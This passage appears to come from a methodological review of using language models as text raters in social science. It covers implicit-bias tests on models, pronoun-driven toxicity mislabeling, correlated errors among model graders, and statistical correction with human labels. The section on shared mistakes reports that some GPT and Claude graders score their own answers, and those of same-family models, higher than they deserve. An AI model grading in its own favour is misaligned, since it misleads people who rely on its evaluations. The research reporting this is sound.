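The system by Xu, Liu and Ai, described earlier, does not use crowd workers either. Nobody appears to have counted how many hypothesis-generating systems still have people rate the texts. The closest figures come from Baumann and colleagues, who reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text in social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 did not address how to validate the model.

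### Stereotyped associations in language models

Language models do not press keys at measurable speeds, so researchers have adapted the IAT for them. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words and two names, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and asked them to write one of the names after each word. A model that writes "Julia" after the family words and "Ben" after the career words shows the association suspected in the crowd workers.

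Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19, though not always in the expected direction. The models did tend to link women with the home. Yet GPT-4, one of the eight, had done well on ordinary bias tests. It answered "not enough info" to 98 percent of questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. It also overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But it tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben lead one on management. A researcher who only asked a model whether it agreed with a stereotype could therefore miss this bias.

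All eight models are now old, and many newer ones reason step by step before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-sorting test with and without such reasoning for 15 stereotypes. A score of 1 means every choice matched the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias.

| Models from | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
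|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but hardly changed it in the other two. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing two different models. Across all the models, the association of women with family and men with careers showed the second-largest reduction of the 15 associations.

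Apsel and Jones also tested associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between the word "cause" and bad events, and found that reasoning did not weaken them. One explanation they suggest is that reasoning leads some models to apply the values they learned in training. If so, reasoning may help less when a rating task does not look like a question about stereotypes. For example, asking a model whether a text mentions family is unlikely to prompt reasoning about fairness to women.

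### Comparing people with models

Oldenhof and colleagues, whose IAT on the Dutch variety Straattaal appeared earlier, also gave seven language models a word-sorting test on the same subject. The human participants averaged a D score of 0.99 for associating Straattaal with migrant backgrounds. The models' scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

D measures differences in response time, while the models' score counts which names they chose, so these numbers don't show that people were more biased than every model. "Implicit" also usually refers to automatic thought in people, but Oldenhof and colleagues point out that for models it mainly means that researchers used an indirect test.

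Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, tried to measure implicit biases in people and models on the same scale. They built networks from the words that people and models associated with given words, then simulated how strongly one word would bring another to mind. They found similarities and differences between human and model biases. They also cite research showing that associations inside a model do not always match the bias in its answers on practical tasks.

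### From sorting words to rating texts

Word-sorting tests make a model write "Julia" or "Ben" after a word such as "wedding", without the option of "neither". A rater who sees no relatives in a text can simply answer "no". A model could therefore give every family word to Julia, scoring the maximum of 1, and still judge correctly that the text about the dress and the dinner mentions no family. The tests show that a model has learned a stereotype, but they don't measure how often it changes a rating.

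*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a task closer to rating, using short stories with an important detail missing. In one, Person A has wrinkles, Person B has smooth skin, and one is helping the other remember a party. The model must say who has trouble remembering things. The right answer is "unknown", because the story does not specify who is helping whom.

Eight models with downloadable weights averaged 87 percent accuracy on stories that named the social groups openly, but only 27 percent on stories that implied them. With irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, accuracy was 93 percent or higher, so the hints about social groups caused the errors. This matters for rating happy moments because the writer's gender usually appears only through details such as a dress.

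Wrong answers would not always create a false difference between corpora. GPT-5-mini was right on only 42 percent of the stories with hints, but its guesses went against the stereotype almost as often as with it. Its bias score was therefore 0.09, on a scale where 1 is fully stereotypical, while the average for the eight downloadable models was 0.31. Vedula and colleagues found gender the least affected of the six social categories, although three models scored above 0.3 for it.

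A prompt with five worked examples and instructions to be fair reduced the eight models' average bias from 0.31 to 0.06. The fairness instructions alone reduced it to 0.13, as did step-by-step reasoning. A researcher rating happy moments could include an example in which a text hints at something without mentioning it. But the stories may exaggerate the risk, because each one contrasts two people and the model must choose which fits a description, while D5's question is about a single text, with no competing answer.

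Researchers can measure a model's rating bias directly by giving it swapped texts, rather than inferring it from such tests. This is easier with a model than with a person, because the model can rate both versions of a text in separate conversations without remembering the first, and rating 1,000 extra copies costs little.

### A mistake that crowd workers did not make

Models can also add errors of their own. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared crowd workers' labels for 1.25 million news comments with those of Claude Haiku 5.5. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku labeled 12 percent of those without "you" or a related word as toxic, and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6 and 10 percent.

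People use "you" more often in replies deep in a discussion, so Haiku wrongly flagged more of those comments as toxic, which created a false finding. From the first comment to the fifth level of replies, toxicity rose by 4.7 percentage points according to Haiku's labels but fell by 0.6 points according to the crowd's.

Yue and Vance then changed "you" to "they" throughout a sample of the discussions and had Haiku label the comments again. That removed 67 percent of the distortion, so the word itself caused much of it. The usual correction, which uses the same error rates for every level of reply, more than doubled the false rise.

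The crowd's labels were treated as correct, so the crowd might have missed some subtle rudeness. But Haiku made the same kind of error on comments that no worker found at all toxic or insulting. A researcher who replaces people with a model may therefore be exchanging one bias for another. This bias concerns a pronoun rather than a social group, however, and does not show that Haiku would read family themes into women's texts.

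### When the proposer and the rater share mistakes

If the same model proposes a hypothesis and rates the texts, its ratings are poor evidence for the hypothesis. Whatever leads it to propose that women write more about family may also lead it to rate a text about a huge dinner as being about family. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model on its own scores, only about a fifth of the apparent improvement showed up in crowd workers' ratings.

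Closely related models can have the same problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models graded other models' answers to questions. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They overrated models from the same company or family the most.

Some models also favour their own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than they deserved. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral models did not. This favouritism probably matters less in D5, where the rater judges happy moments that people wrote. The greater danger there is a shared way of interpreting those moments.

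Using a rater from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of models from different companies were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic judge and found that the two made many of the same mistakes. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason.

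Adding raters also improves precision less when their errors are shared. If the errors of k raters have a correlation of r, their average is about as precise as that of k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent raters. Three models with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that in up to 28 percent of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when every vote was counted as independent, but not when the test kept votes on the same example together. Researchers can avoid this mistake by averaging the ratings of each text before they test V, though any shared bias would remain.

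### How often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues used labels from 18 language models to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and those from the smallest models about half the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Random labels did so in 8 percent, which suggests that GPT-4o's mistakes were often related to which group a text belonged to.

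The 26 percent probably overstates how often a model finds a difference where none exists. Baumann and colleagues counted a hypothesis as false whenever the p-value from the human labels was above 0.05, so some of these "false" differences may have been real but small. Models made the most errors near that threshold. GPT-4o is also an old model, but a newer one may not be reliable either. Yue and Vance found that in 70 to 100 percent of samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku 5.5 and the crowd reached different conclusions about whether toxicity rises, falls or stays level.

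Researchers can also obtain a false result by trying several models and prompts. For 94 percent of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried.

### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

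A small set of human labels can correct a much larger set from a model. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), two of the main methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, both date from 2023. The simplest version of the first, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it, is

corrected rate = model's rate on many texts − average of (model's label − human label) on a few texts

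Suppose a model rates 10,000 happy moments from each corpus and makes the same errors as the crowd in the worked example. People then label another 500 randomly chosen moments from each corpus without mistakes, and the model labels these too.

| | Corpus A (women) | Corpus B (men) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rate on 10,000 texts | 28.6% | 20.6% | 8.0 points |
| Model's rate minus human rate on 500 texts | 8.6 points | 0.6 points | 8.0 points |
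| Corrected rate | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |

The corrected V is typically zero, with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.033. The 500 human labels per corpus would give ±0.05 alone, so adding the model's labels gives the same precision as about 1,100 human labels per corpus. As with the earlier correction, each corpus needs its own correction, because subtracting the overall average of 4.6 points from both rates would leave V at 0.08.

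Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each text, so researchers can use the corrected labels in a regression that also accounts for, say, whether the writer is a parent. If people check one text in 20, each disagreement counts 20 times. A text that the model labels 1 and a person labels 0 receives a corrected label of 1 − 20 = −19. That value makes no sense for a single text, but it offsets similar mistakes in the texts that nobody checked. People can check some kinds of text more often than others, such as those with a cue to the writer's gender, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

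Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods like these brought false positives down to the intended level but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. In the example above, 100 human labels per corpus would give an interval of about ±0.07, too wide to detect most true differences of 0.05. Using 100 human labels alone, Baumann and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction.

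All of this assumes that the human labels are right. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate of the average human label, even when the model is biased. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates the same average. If people and the model make the same mistakes on the same happy moments, their labels never differ and the correction is zero. V stays at 0.08 and its interval shrinks to about ±0.012, so the false finding looks more certain.

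The method needs relatively few human labels, so researchers can collect them carefully, with trained raters, strict questions and masked group cues. If masking reduces the false V in the human labels to 0.02, as in the earlier example, the corrected V will also be about 0.02, however biased the model is.
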